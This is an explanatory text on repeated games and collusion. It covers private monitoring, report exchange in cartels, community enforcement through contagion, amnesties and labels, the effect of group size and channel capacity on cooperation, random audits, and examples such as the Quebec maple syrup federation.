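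A signal that proves cheating also stops the unravelling. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) describes two firms that choose how much to produce. Each receives its own price, which differs from the expected price by a limited random amount. If a firm's price falls lower than it could if both firms were honest, the firm knows that its rival has overproduced, whereas the farmer put his bad signal down to noise.

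The rival may not realise that the firm has found out, so the firm raises its own output in the next period to let the rival know that the price war has begun. If the random differences are small enough, the firms can share the full monopoly profit at any discount factor above 0.53, the same threshold as under perfect monitoring. This would not work in Green and Porter's market, where demand can be weak enough to explain any price.

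### Exchanging reports

Players can also create a shared signal by telling one another what they have seen. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima showed that a folk theorem then holds for private monitoring. In their models, players publicly report their private signals, sometimes after a delay, and base rewards and punishments on the reports.

The players also need a reason to report truthfully. If the farmer had to compensate the carpenter whenever the carpenter reported bad work, the carpenter would complain every week. If a miller joins the arrangement, the farmer can pay the miller instead, and the carpenter neither gains nor loses by what he reports. With 10% errors, cheating raises the chance of a bad report by 80 percentage points, so a payment of 0.625 cancels a gain of 0.5. If each of the three judges one of the others and the third receives the payment,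 honest traders pay as often as they receive and earn 1 each on average.

With only two traders, there is no third person to receive the penalty, so a penalty that leaves the judge with no reason to lie has to be wasted. With weekly reports, this waste lowers each trader's average payoff by 0.0625 a week, to 0.94. Delay reduces the waste, as it did with public signals. If the traders report every two weeks and punish only when both signals were bad, their average payoff rises to 0.97, although the penalty has to be ten times as large. The towns needed someone to hide the early readings from them, but the carpenter doesn't see the farmer's judgments until the report, so he cannot adjust his conduct to them.

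According to Heller, equilibria of this kind are more stable than belief-free ones because players strictly prefer to cooperate and are indifferent only about whether to report truthfully. That indifference is still a weakness, since a trader who held a slight grudge or accepted a small bribe would have a reason to lie.

Mouraviev (2006), in *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication*, notes that the 1998 papers did not establish what players could achieve without communicating, so they could not measure what communication adds. He compares collusion with and without communication in a simpler model, where firms see a common price and can meet to exchange reports they cannot falsify. At each meeting, they risk being discovered and fined by antitrust authorities.

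Suppose the price is equally likely to be 60 or 40 when two firms keep to their agreement. If one firm expands output enough to lower the price by 20, the price will be either 40 or 20. At 20 its rival knows that it has cheated, but at 40 the rival may blame weak demand. The rival therefore detects the cheating only half the time, but would always detect it if it had reports of past output.

Mouraviev found that meetings are worth the risk only for firms of intermediate patience, and only if the fine is not too large. Very patient firms can deter hidden cheating without meeting. Impatient firms are more tempted to cheat openly, and reports do nothing to prevent that.

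### What cartels report and what they hide

Real cartels do exchange figures, often at great legal risk. Harrington and Skrzypacz returned to the subject in 2011 with a model in which each firm's prices and sales are private. They found conditions under which firms report their sales truthfully, and those that report selling too much pay those that report selling too little, as in the lysine cartel's buying scheme. The agreements in citric acid, lysine and vitamins broadly fit this model.

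A firm that has sold too much would rather hide it, so cartels often check the figures. Makers of choline chloride, an animal feed additive, met every six months to compare their sales and verified the figures through the chemical industry's European trade association, according to a European Commission decision that Mouraviev cites. Members of the vitamin cartel had senior managers audit their sales volumes, and other cartels may hire outside auditors. These precautions suggest that cartel members rely more on evidence than on the delicate incentives for honesty in the 1998 models.

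David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied the records of the Sugar Institute, whose members kept inventing new secret discounts. In Mouraviev's account of their 2001 study, the members' regular meetings made the cartel more efficient, helped it detect cheating, and prevented mistakes about whether anyone had cheated. The farmer and the carpenter have no such meetings to prevent mistakes. If they could discuss the spoiled cheese, the farmer might persuade the carpenter that it was good when it left his farm.

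However, more information can also hurt a cartel. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Sugaya and Wolitzky observed that several recent cartels had kept their members' data secret from one another. They showed that this secrecy can raise profits, because a firm that knows more about its rivals' markets can better time its cheating.

For example, suppose a firm could gain 3 by invading a rival's market in a busy week and 1 in a quiet week, and the two are equally likely. Punishment would cost it 2.5. If the firm sees the rival's sales figures in time, it will invade in a busy week. If it doesn't, it expects to gain only 2, so it will stay away. Sugaya and Wolitzky also found conditions under which transparency does help, so the best policy depends on what the data reveal. A cartel can gain by sharing its members' old sales figures, which may show whether someone has cheated, and hiding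 their latest orders, which may show when cheating would pay.

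## Kandori and enforcement among strangers

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied communities whose members keep changing partners. Someone who cheats a stranger has little to fear from the victim, whom he may not meet again for years, so other people have to impose the penalty. Kandori showed that this can work when people know only what has happened to them, and also when everyone carries a label that shows their standing.

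### How contagion spreads

Suppose the farmer, the carpenter, the miller and a weaver trade through a broker, who pairs them at random each week and conceals their names, so nobody can single out a cheat. Each trader sees correctly whether this week's partner was honest, but learns nothing about the other pair. Under Kandori's first scheme, called contagion, each trader is honest until he has cheated or met a cheat, and then cheats everyone from then on.

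The table shows what follows if the farmer cheats the carpenter in week 1.

| Week | Who cheats | Chance that the farmer meets an honest partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The farmer | 100% |
| 2 | The farmer and the carpenter | 67% |
| 3 | All four (67%) or still only two (33%) | 22% |
| 4 | All four (89%) or still only two (11%) | 7% |
| 5 | All four (96%) or still only two (4%) | 2% |

In week 2, there is a one in three chance that the broker pairs the farmer with the carpenter, in which case the cheating does not spread. Otherwise each of them meets an honest trader, and all four cheat from week 3 onwards.

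For the scheme to work, nobody must want to start the contagion. The farmer earns 1 + g from each honest partner he cheats and nothing from the others, so honesty is worth at least as much as cheating when

1/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 + g)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

With g = 0.5, δ has to be at least 0.54, compared with one third for two people who always trade with each other. *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) derives general formulas showing that the threshold rises with both the temptation and the size of the community. It rises slowly with size because the number of cheats can double every week, so contagion could reach 1,000 people in ten weeks and a million in 20.

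### Why the victim may not pass it on

The carpenter must also be willing to cheat in week 2, and this condition is harder to meet. He knows that only he and the farmer have turned to cheating so far. If his next partner is honest, cheating gains him g. If his next partner is the farmer, cheating saves him ℓ. But if he stays honest for one more week, he may leave one trader honest whom he could exploit in week 3. Weighing these by their probabilities, he passes the contagion on only if

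2g/3 + ℓ/3 ≥ 2δ(1 + g)/9.

With g and ℓ both at 0.5, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is at most 0.33, so he cheats. With g and ℓ both at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.22, so he would rather cooperate for another week, and the threat meant to restrain the farmer is not credible.

Patience makes the first condition easier to satisfy and the second harder, because a patient trader has more to lose by starting a breakdown but also more to gain by slowing one down. A small temptation has the same two effects.

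Kandori met the second condition by assuming that ℓ, the loss from being honest with a cheat, is large enough for the given g and number of players. In the example, 0.46 is enough. Camera and Gioffré showed that a loss of N − 2 is always enough in a community of N people, or 2 for four traders and 998 for 1,000. This bound is higher than necessary, but the required loss does grow with the community. Among 1,000 people, a trader who has just met the first cheat has only a 1 in 999 chance of meeting him again next week, so ℓ barely affects his decision. If slowing the contagion were worth 0.1 more to him than the immediate gain from cheating, ℓ would have to be about 100 to make him cheat. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, calls such losses implausible.

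Contagion also relies on the fact that a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains immediately by punishing. Pei contrasts this with games in which buyers decide whether to trust sellers. A buyer who has met one bad seller gains nothing by refusing to trust the next, who is probably good, so she doesn't spread the contagion. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz found a more elaborate scheme for such games, in which buyers delay their response until they can expect many other people to be cheating already.

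### Ellison's amnesties

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed the need for a large ℓ by making the punishment milder. Each week, a public lottery decides whether to declare an amnesty, after which everyone is honest again. Contagion affects later weeks only if no amnesty has intervened, so both conditions keep the same form, with δx in place of δ, where x is the probability of no amnesty in a given week.

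For the traders with g and ℓ at 0.1, δx must be at least 0.21 to meet the first condition and at most 0.41 to meet the second. If δ is 0.9, any weekly chance of amnesty between 55% and 77% satisfies both.

Ellison proved that such a value always exists if players are sufficiently patient, whatever g, ℓ and the size of the community. This is because each additional cheat does less harm than the last. If contagion runs its course among the four traders, a lone cheat can expect to meet two honest partners, counting the current week's. With two cheats, each can expect one, with three a third of one, and with four none. The second cheat therefore reduces the first cheat's expected number of honest partners by one, the third by two thirds, and the fourth by one third. Ellison set the chance of amnesty so that the threat of contagion is only just enough to stop someone from starting it. A victim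 loses less by spreading the contagion, so the threat does not stop him from cheating in turn.

The same amnesty rule can work for players with different levels of patience. In the example, a 60% chance works for every discount factor above 0.53. Ellison also showed that players can do without the lottery through his method of dividing one repeated game into several.

Amnesties also limit the damage from mistakes. Under Kandori's scheme, a single slip eventually ends cooperation everywhere, and slips are common in large communities. If each of 1,000 people cheats by accident once in 1,000 weeks, at least one of them does so in 63% of weeks. Ellison proved that if everyone cheats by accident with a small enough probability, his strategies remain an equilibrium, and that the average payoff of very patient players approaches 1 as mistakes become rarer. But how small the probability must be depends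 on the size of the community, which he took as given, so his proof does not establish either result for a growing community with a fixed error rate.

### What a label must record

Kandori's second scheme lets people punish only the guilty. Each person carries a label that a partner can see, and a fixed rule updates it after every meeting. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, explains that the label gives the number of periods for which others should still sanction the person. Anyone who deviates from the scheme, including by failing to sanction a guilty partner, gets a new term of punishment.

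In a simple version for the four traders, punishment lasts one week. Two traders with clean labels are honest with each other. A clean trader cheats a guilty one, who has to be honest in return. If two guilty traders meet, both cheat. Whoever follows these rules has a clean label the next week. A trader who cheats a clean partner gains g now but loses 1 + ℓ next week, when he earns −ℓ instead of 1. A guilty trader who refuses to be honest with a clean one avoids losing ℓ but is punished again the next week. The scheme works if both g and ℓ are at most δ(1 + ℓ). If both are 0.5, δ has to be at least one third, however many traders there are. The trader who carries out the punishment earns 1 + g, so he has no reason to shirk.

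A record showing only who had cheated would not be enough, because the miller must keep his clean label if he cheats a guilty farmer, as the rule demands. Judging him therefore requires knowing both traders' actions and labels. Jindani points out that without labels, one would need to know whether the farmer had deserved to be cheated, which depends on whom the farmer had met before, and so on back through time. The label condenses this history into one number.

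Kandori proved a folk theorem showing that a community that uses labels can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. The effects of a mistake also die out once the offender has completed the punishment. But the model assumes a clearinghouse that recognises every violation and updates every label correctly. Kandori thought that how a community might do this was perhaps the most important question he had left open.

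Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite (1995) similarly assumed that a pair's new values of what they called statuses depend only on the actions and statuses of those two people. They mainly studied infinitely large populations, in which no individual can change how many guilty people the others will meet. Kandori's scheme works in communities of any size, provided the payoffs allow others to reward those who carry out sanctions.

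In Jindani's model, a comparison with the majority replaces the clearinghouse. Everyone meets several partners in each period, so the way most people treat a guilty person shows what the rule required. Others then need to know only whether someone recently acted differently from the majority. This works when people sometimes act by mistake, but fails if the only errors are in what people observe. A player who sees a partner deviate from the majority then assumes he has misread the record, just as the farmer dismissed his bad signal.

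### How much noise a community can bear

Ellison's result covers only rare mistakes. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2023), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, studied what happens when honest dealings often fail. In their model, members of a very large population meet at random and see each other's past successes and failures. A deal always fails if either partner defects, and fails with probability p even if both cooperate. The record shows that a deal failed but not why, so it lacks the information that Kandori's labels contain.

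Fudenberg and Wolitzky considered equilibria in which two partners never settle for mutual defection when cooperating would also be stable and better for both. The best scheme is a tolerant form of contagion. After a failed deal, a random draw decides whether a cooperator becomes a defector for good. Cooperators refuse to cooperate with defectors, which counts as another failure, so some innocent people become defectors too. Newcomers start as cooperators. If people expect to stay long enough, the share of cooperators is

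m = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/(1 − p)],

and the average payoff is m², the chance that two cooperators meet. If the expression under the root is negative, no cooperation is possible. The table compares this payoff with what a fixed pair can earn under the earlier formula, 1 − g/(L − 1), where L is now 1/p.

| Chance that an honest deal fails | Community, g = 0.1 | Fixed pair, g = 0.1 | Community, g = 0.5 | Fixed pair, g = 0.5 |
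|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 12% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.93 |

Cooperation in the community ends abruptly when the failure rate exceeds 11% at g = 0.5, but survives failure rates of up to 67% at g = 0.1. If g is above 1, cooperation is impossible at any failure rate. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities are best suited to low-stakes relationships, such as exchanging advice or job recommendations. When there is more to gain by cheating, a fixed partnership may do better even if the community offers more profitable deals.

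### People who always cheat

Mistakes are occasional, but some people may cheat whatever the others do. Ellison warned that one "crazy" player who always defected would stop contagion from enforcing cooperation. An amnesty can't help for long, because that player immediately starts a new outbreak of defection.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that no other scheme can solve this problem in a large anonymous community. Suppose each of 10,000 traders has an independent 1% chance of being a permanent cheat. About 100 will be, but 101 is almost as likely as 100. An ordinary trader who decides to cheat every week makes the community look as if it had one more permanent cheat. The others can't respond strongly to one extra cheat, because they would then respond just as strongly to ordinary variation in the number of cheats. He therefore meets almost as many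 honest partners as before and earns more from each.

With g and ℓ at 0.5, their bound limits the average payoff in this community to about 0.2, compared with 1 for full cooperation. In a community of a million, the limit is about 0.02. More patience does not raise these limits, and neither does better information about past actions, because traders still don't know whom they are facing. An early draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), suggests that a community could divide itself into smaller groups, though it would lose some profitable trades.

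In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021), traders do recognise one another. If the same two people meet often, they can use Grim against each other and ignore what happens elsewhere. But among 1,000 traders with a weekly discount factor δ of 0.99, any two meet about once in 1,000 weeks, and a payoff that far away is worth 0.00004 of the same payoff now. Third parties therefore have to punish cheats, and must know who they are. If traders can't talk, each learns only whether the current week's partner cheated, so keeping track of N people takes time proportional to N. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that average payoffs fall to those of mutual defection as (1 − δ)N grows without limit.

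Traders can overcome this obstacle by talking to each other. Before each deal, partners exchange blacklists of people who have cheated an honest trader, and each then cheats anyone on the combined list. The time for news to reach everyone can be as short as a number of weeks proportional to log N. Cooperation becomes possible when (1 − δ) log N is close to zero. For the 1,000 traders, (1 − δ) log N is 0.07, while (1 − δ)N is 10.

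As in the 1998 models of private monitoring, traders neither gain nor lose from what they report. The simple scheme is also only approximately an equilibrium, because a trader who learned that nearly everyone was a permanent cheat would gain by cheating the few who weren't. Sugaya and Wolitzky fix this with a more complicated scheme, in which people cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are willing to. Nobody in their model cheats by accident, so honest traders never end up on a blacklist for a single slip.

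Traders don't need to talk to each other if each can see the current partner's standing. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this information can support cooperation even in an infinite population, whereas a few random facts a week about other people would not help. Traders can remain anonymous as long as each has a reliable label showing their standing.

Contagion does not depend on anonymity, since traders who knew each other's names could still follow it. Anonymity matters once the community contains permanent cheats, because it prevents people from singling them out. Even being able to identify them isn't always enough. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) considers large groups that rely on voluntary contributions to a public good, where some members never contribute. Such a group can sustain contributions only if it can penalize individuals who don't contribute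 as well as reward those who do.

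## Why large groups need more information

In Kandori's communities, somebody always sees a defection, but it is difficult to get the news to everyone else. In a large group that relies on one public signal, all members have the same information, but it may be too little for them to tell whether anyone has deliberately defected.

### One alarm for a whole lake

Suppose a lake has an alarm that sounds in every week when at least one town dumps waste, and never otherwise. A town that intends not to dump does so by accident in 2% of weeks, perhaps because a valve sticks, and a town that intends to dump fails to do so equally often. These slips are independent across towns. The payoffs are expected values that already account for slips, and g is 0.5. The towns respond to the alarm with collective punishment.

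If all N towns try to hold back, the alarm sounds with probability

p = 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

If one of them tries to dump, the alarm stays silent only if that town fails and no other town slips, so

q = 1 − 0.02 × 0.98ᴺ⁻¹.

The table gives the likelihood ratio and the best payoff under the earlier formula, 1 − g/(L − 1).

| Towns | False-alarm rate p | Likelihood ratio L | Best average payoff | Lowest δ that supports it |
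|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 24.8 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 18% | 5.4 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.56 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.15 | 0 | none |

The detection rate is at least 98% in every row, so deliberate dumping almost always sets off the alarm. But on a lake with 50 towns, the alarm would sound in most weeks even if no town dumped deliberately. A town's decision affects the alarm only if no other town has slipped. The chance of that is 98% with two towns, 37% with 50 and 14% with 100. With 54 towns or more, the agreement fails however patient the towns are.

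If the towns never made errors, the same alarm would work on a lake of any size, and the required discount factor would stay at one third. Sugaya and Wolitzky use a similar example in *Repeated Games with Many Players* to explain why their theory of large groups assumes that individual players make small, independent errors.

### When a single player stops mattering

Economists first met this problem when two models of a large market gave different results. In the first, there is a continuum of infinitely small traders. No trader affects the total, so nobody can detect or punish a deviation, and each trader does whatever is most profitable today. In the second, there are many traders, but a finite number, and they see the total exactly, so they can detect and punish even a tiny deviation. Adding noise to the total in the second model reconciles the two, because even a little noise can hide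 a tiny deviation.

Edward Green showed this in 1980, four years before his paper with Porter, for groups that use trigger strategies. Hamid Sabourian showed it without that restriction in 1990. Both assumed that the game was anonymous, meaning that only the number of players taking each action mattered, not who they were.

*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) drops this assumption. It studies one large player facing many small ones, whose actions the large player may observe separately but with noise. If the number of actions available to the large player stays bounded as the number of small players grows, the equilibria approach those of the continuum model. For example, a government with only three possible policies cannot give each of a million citizens a separate incentive, even if it keeps a record on each of them.

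Nabil al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky reached related results by studying how much influence individuals can have on a collective outcome. If 101 people vote by tossing fair coins, each has an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. With 10,001 people, the chance is 0.8%. In a large group, a threat that depends on such an outcome does little to deter any one player, because that player's action is unlikely to change the outcome.

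Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measured this influence with differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists use to protect personal data. It requires that changing one person's entry in a database barely alters the probability of any result. In a repeated game, a change in one player's action must similarly have little effect on what the others see. Formally, for every event E and every change from action profile a to a′ by a single player,

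P(E given a) ≤ e^ε × P(E given a′) + γ,

where ε and γ are small numbers. When γ is 0, no likelihood ratio can exceed e^ε, which is 1.105 at ε = 0.1.

Suppose one player's action changes the probability of any event by at most 1 percentage point, and payoffs in future periods lie between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.95, the future is worth at most 19, so defecting lowers a player's expected future payoff by at most 0.19. No scheme of rewards and punishments can deter a defection that gains 0.5. Pai and colleagues proved that when ε and γ are small enough for a given discount factor, players in every period choose something close to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Their result covers both private and public signals, and it gives a bound for groups of finite size, whereas the earlier theorems described only the limit.

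### How much information restraint requires

These papers hold the discount factor fixed as the group grows, whereas the folk theorem holds the group fixed as its members become more patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky let group size, patience and information vary together, because a player with a discount factor of 0.99 may be patient enough for a group of ten but not for one of 10,000.

In the model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome, such as dumping or not dumping. Outcomes are independent across players, and each possible outcome has a probability of at least π, whatever the player does. The public signal depends on actions only through these outcomes. For the towns, π is 0.02. The model also fits a team whose members each succeed or fail at a task with a probability that depends on their effort.

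The model measures information by channel capacity, C, a concept from the theory of communication. The starting point is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcomes, X, that comes from observing the signal, Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x) P(y given x) log[P(y given x)/P(y)],

where the sum runs over all combinations of outcomes and signals. C is the largest value this can take for any behaviour by the players. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible signals. An alarm that either sounds or stays silent therefore carries at most log 2, or 0.69, which is one bit.

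Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that in every equilibrium,

average gain from defecting ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × C/N] × κ(π) × ū,

where ū is the range of a player's payoffs and

κ(π) = √2 × (1 − 2π)/π.

The left side is what players could still gain, on average, by defecting whenever they are supposed to hold back. Sustained restraint requires this gain to be large. If the right side is close to zero, players can do little except what benefits them most today.

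For example, suppose holding back takes 0.5 from a town's payoff and produces benefits of 1.5 shared equally by all the towns on the lake. On a large lake, g is then close to 0.5 and ū is 2. With one alarm and δ = 0.95, the bound rules out full restraint among more than about 970,000 towns. With four times as many, the towns can hold back at most half the time. Collective punishment with this alarm already fails at 54 towns. The bound is much looser because it has to cover every possible scheme and because κ is large, about 68, when slips are rare.

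The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirements grow. If the group doubles in size, keeping the bound the same requires twice as much information or about twice as much patience, measured by δ/(1 − δ). At a fixed discount factor, the number of bits needed for cooperation is proportional to N. Methods like those in the earlier papers could rule out cooperation only when (1 − δ)²N was large compared with the available information, whereas this theorem requires (1 − δ)N to be large by the same comparison. At δ = 0.99, the new condition applies to groups roughly 100 times smaller.

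The proof builds on the limit from *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, in which the deterrent depends on detectability. A town's action affects the alarm only through that town's outcome, so the action can visibly change the alarm only if the alarm carries information about the outcome. The amount of this information therefore limits detectability. Because outcomes are independent, the information about individual towns adds up to at most C, so the average per town is at most C/N.

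Some of the information may not help at all. Suppose two towns each dump half the time, independently of each other, and a signal shows only whether the number of towns that dumped was odd or even. This signal carries one bit about the pair but reveals nothing about either town alone.

Like the earlier limit it rests on, the bound also applies to private signals, however players share them. Better communication within the group therefore cannot make up for a shortage of information.

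### Aggregate signals and separate signals

A market price, the level of a fish stock and a team's output each combine everyone's conduct into one number. A price can take infinitely many values, but noise makes nearby values hard to tell apart. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that if the noise doesn't shrink as the group grows, C stays below a fixed limit. Cooperation then requires patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), to grow at least in proportion to N.

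Separate signals for each member avoid this problem because each new member adds a signal. Customer ratings on eBay and Airbnb give each seller or host a score, so C grows with the number of people rated and C/N stays about the same. Random matching has the same property, since each player sees what one partner did. The required patience then need not rise in proportion to group size, though information about what a player did may still have to reach other players.

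Group size matters less if only a few members are tempted to defect. In a market with one seller who could cut quality to save money and 10,000 buyers who gain nothing by cheating, one signal about the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. If slips occur 2% of the time, Sugaya and Wolitzky's formulas for such a market give an average payoff of 0.98, out of a possible 1, at any discount factor above about 0.52. Their general bound allows for this because it limits the average temptation across the group, which one tempted seller barely affects.

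Whether slips are independent also matters. If a storm makes every valve on the lake stick at once, accidents happen together, so a quiet week may still be good evidence that no one dumped. The theorem also covers slips that are independent between clusters of K players but not within them, with KC replacing C in the bound. If everyone belongs to a single cluster, the bound no longer depends on group size.

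### Random audits

A group can produce separate signals without watching everyone all the time. Suppose an inspector checks each town with probability *a* every week. The inspector makes no errors, the towns never slip, and a town caught dumping loses all the benefits of the agreement for good. At δ = 0.95, those benefits are worth 19 from next week on, so a town holds back if

0.5 ≤ 19*a*.

An audit probability of about 2.6% a week is enough to deter dumping. A town that dumped continually would get away with it for 38 weeks on average, but it would gain less from this than it would lose when the agreement ended.

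Each town compares its own gain with its own risk, and neither depends on N, the number of towns. The total number of audits required still grows with N. Ten towns require about one audit every four weeks, 1,000 require 26 a week, and 10,000 require 263 a week. Each audit provides at most one bit of information, so 1,000 towns rely on up to 26 bits a week, compared with one from the alarm.

Audits also work when towns sometimes slip. If each town slips 2% of the time and is audited with probability *a*, the inspector finds dumping with probability 0.02*a* when the town means to hold back and 0.98*a* when it means to dump. The likelihood ratio is 49 regardless of the number of towns, whereas the alarm's ratio fell to 1.15 with 100 towns. The required audit rate rises only to about 2.8%, and a town expects an average payoff of 0.99, assuming that other towns replace any excluded by mistake.

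With only 26 audits a week, the towns have to be more patient as their number grows. Among 10,000 towns, each has a 0.26% chance of being audited each week. Without slips, this deters dumping only if δ is at least about 0.995.

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that random audits come close to the best possible use of scarce information. Suppose each player's outcome becomes public with probability C/N, independently of the others. Players can then sustain almost any payoffs that improve on the one-shot equilibrium as long as

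(1 − δ) × N × log N / C

is close to zero. Cooperation is impossible when (1 − δ)N/C is very large, so the two conditions differ only by the factor log N. This factor is 6.9 for 1,000 players and 13.8 for a million.

The proof divides the game into long blocks of periods. During a block, each player builds up a balance of rewards and penalties that depends only on signals about that player. The group settles this balance by adjusting payoffs in the next block. If one player's balance becomes too large to settle, normal play breaks down for everyone. The factor log N arises because the blocks must be long enough to make this unlikely for all N players at once.

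Stage-game payoffs must also stay within fixed limits as the group grows. The theorem does not cover a market where each new firm brings new customers and a price-cutter can capture all of them, because the gain from defecting then rises with N. Sugaya and Wolitzky also do not know whether the same condition is enough when a signal mixes information about several players.

### Punishing the whole group

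The towns could also improve their alarm by tolerating a few accidents. Suppose they see exactly which towns dumped each week, and all abandon the agreement for good if the number of dumpers reaches some threshold. The next table gives the threshold that requires the least patience, again with a 2% slip rate and g = 0.5.

| Towns | Average number of accidents | Punish everyone if at least this many dump | Lowest δ | Average payoff |
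|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 31 | 0.997 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 303 | 0.9999999999999 | 0.03 |

With counting, 100 towns can sustain the agreement, which they could not do with the simple alarm. But 10,000 towns would need a discount factor within about a ten-trillionth of 1. If they made one decision a week, they would have to care about payoffs more than 100 billion years away.

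The threshold has to be high enough that one extra dumping raises the risk of punishment by at least half. With 10,000 towns, that means a threshold of about 300 dumpings, more than seven standard deviations above the average of 200. A count that high almost never occurs by chance, and it remains very rare when one town cheats, so the punishment must be enormous to deter cheating.

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a general version of this for co-linear equilibria, in which everyone's future payoffs always move along a single line. These include price wars that hurt all firms equally, as well as equilibria in which a group is split into two camps and one gains whenever the other loses. Cooperation in a co-linear equilibrium is impossible unless 1/(1 − δ) is roughly exponential in the size of the group. With targeted punishment and separate signals, 1/(1 − δ) only has to grow slightly faster than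 N/C.

The towns in the last table already know exactly who dumped, so channel capacity plays no part in this result. If they use that knowledge only to decide whether to punish everyone, they waste almost all of it. Targeted punishment works much better, even when information is so scarce that most members are not inspected in most periods.

Sugaya and Wolitzky connect this to David Hume's example of draining a meadow. Hume thought two neighbours could agree to do it because each knows that shirking would mean "the abandoning of the whole project", but that a thousand people could not. The theorem supports him if abandoning the project is the group's only threat.

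### Rewards, fines and members who never cooperate

Even complete information about individuals may not be enough to sustain cooperation if some members never cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* explains this difficulty with a property called population dominance. An action is population dominant if anyone who takes it earns more than the population's average payoff, by a margin at least proportional to the share of people who act differently.

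In a group of 1,000 towns with the same costs and benefits as before, suppose that ten never hold back. If the other 990 hold back, every town receives benefits of about 1.49. Holding back reduces each cooperating town's payoff by 0.5, to about 0.99, while the ten keep 1.49. Payments among the cooperating towns can't raise their average above 0.99, because they only move money from one of these towns to another. An ordinary town would therefore do better by copying the ten.

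Suppose each town has an independent chance of being stubborn, meaning that it never cooperates. The group then cannot easily deter another town from imitating the stubborn ones, because one more uncooperative town looks like ordinary variation, as it would in an anonymous community. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that cooperation therefore disappears in large populations when the stubborn members' action is population dominant, however patient the others are and however well they observe one another.

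If each town that dumps has to pay a compulsory fine of 1, its payoff falls to 0.49, and an ordinary town does better by holding back. Rewards can also work if they come from outside the group. For example, a single rich employer can pay each worker who makes an effort, although the same workers could not sustain that effort by paying one another.

Fines are unnecessary if cooperators can withhold enough of the benefit from a defector. Suppose helping a partner lowers the helper's payoff by 1, raises the partner's by 3, and raises every other member's by some amount. In a large group, people can punish a known defector by refusing to help him, as long as each bystander gains less than 1. Above that level, the defector gains so much when others help one another that refusing to help him no longer keeps his payoff below the average.

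In their 2020 paper on anonymous groups, Sugaya and Wolitzky applied a similar argument to firms that choose how much to produce. If demand is linear and some firms may always behave the same way, industry profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows.

### Large cartels

The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is a large cartel that uses targeted punishment. The government-approved federation organizes more than 7,000 producers, who account for over 90% of Canadian maple syrup. Relying on press reports from 2016 and 2018, Sugaya and Wolitzky write that the federation monitors each member's sales. Producers who break its rules can have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded. They also face fines and legal action, and may eventually lose their farms.

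A price war would be a poor substitute. If producers made independent mistakes as often as the towns do, this collective punishment would require a discount factor between the table's values for 1,000 and 10,000 towns. Sugaya and Wolitzky see no sign that individual producers hold back for fear of starting a price war.

The federation fits the theory's account of how large groups enforce restraint, but it does not show that they can do so unaided, because a private cartel cannot ask a court to seize a member's farm. Elinor Ostrom's studies of fishers, farmers and herders who manage shared resources provide better evidence on that question. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite her work for the same combination of accurate monitoring and sanctions against individual offenders.

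Evidence on the size and duration of ordinary cartels is harder to interpret. In Levenstein and Suslow's survey, cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between industry concentration and collusion. Small groups of firms may collude without a formal agreement, which keeps them out of the records, while large groups may form a cartel only where a trade association can collect figures on each member. A comparison of known cartels can therefore understate how much harder collusion becomes as the number of firms grows.

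## When the gain from defecting grows

The bakers, towns and traders have mostly faced a gain from defecting, g, of 0.5. When the gain is larger, cooperation requires more patience even if players see everything, and also better detection if monitoring is noisy. The last two columns of the table apply the formula for collective punishment on a public signal, with δ = 0.95.

| Gain from defecting g | Lowest δ under perfect monitoring | Likelihood ratio L must exceed | Lowest detection rate q if p is 10% | Lowest detection rate q if p is 1% |
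|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 18% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 41% | 14% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 | none | 57% |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, L cannot exceed 10 even if the signal catches every defection, so restraint is impossible at g = 9, however patient the players are.

Suppose p is 10% and q is 50%. As g rises from 0.5 to 2.6, the punishment must become about five times as severe, and false alarms reduce the best average payoff from 0.88 to 0.35. Just above 2.6, the agreement collapses and the payoff drops to 0. Under perfect monitoring, the players would keep earning 1 until g reached 19.

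The gain in these figures is relative to the value of future restraint. If a market permanently doubles in size, the profit from undercutting and the profit from keeping to the agreement both double, so g stays the same. A temporary boom raises the profit from undercutting today but not the profits that a cheat would lose later.

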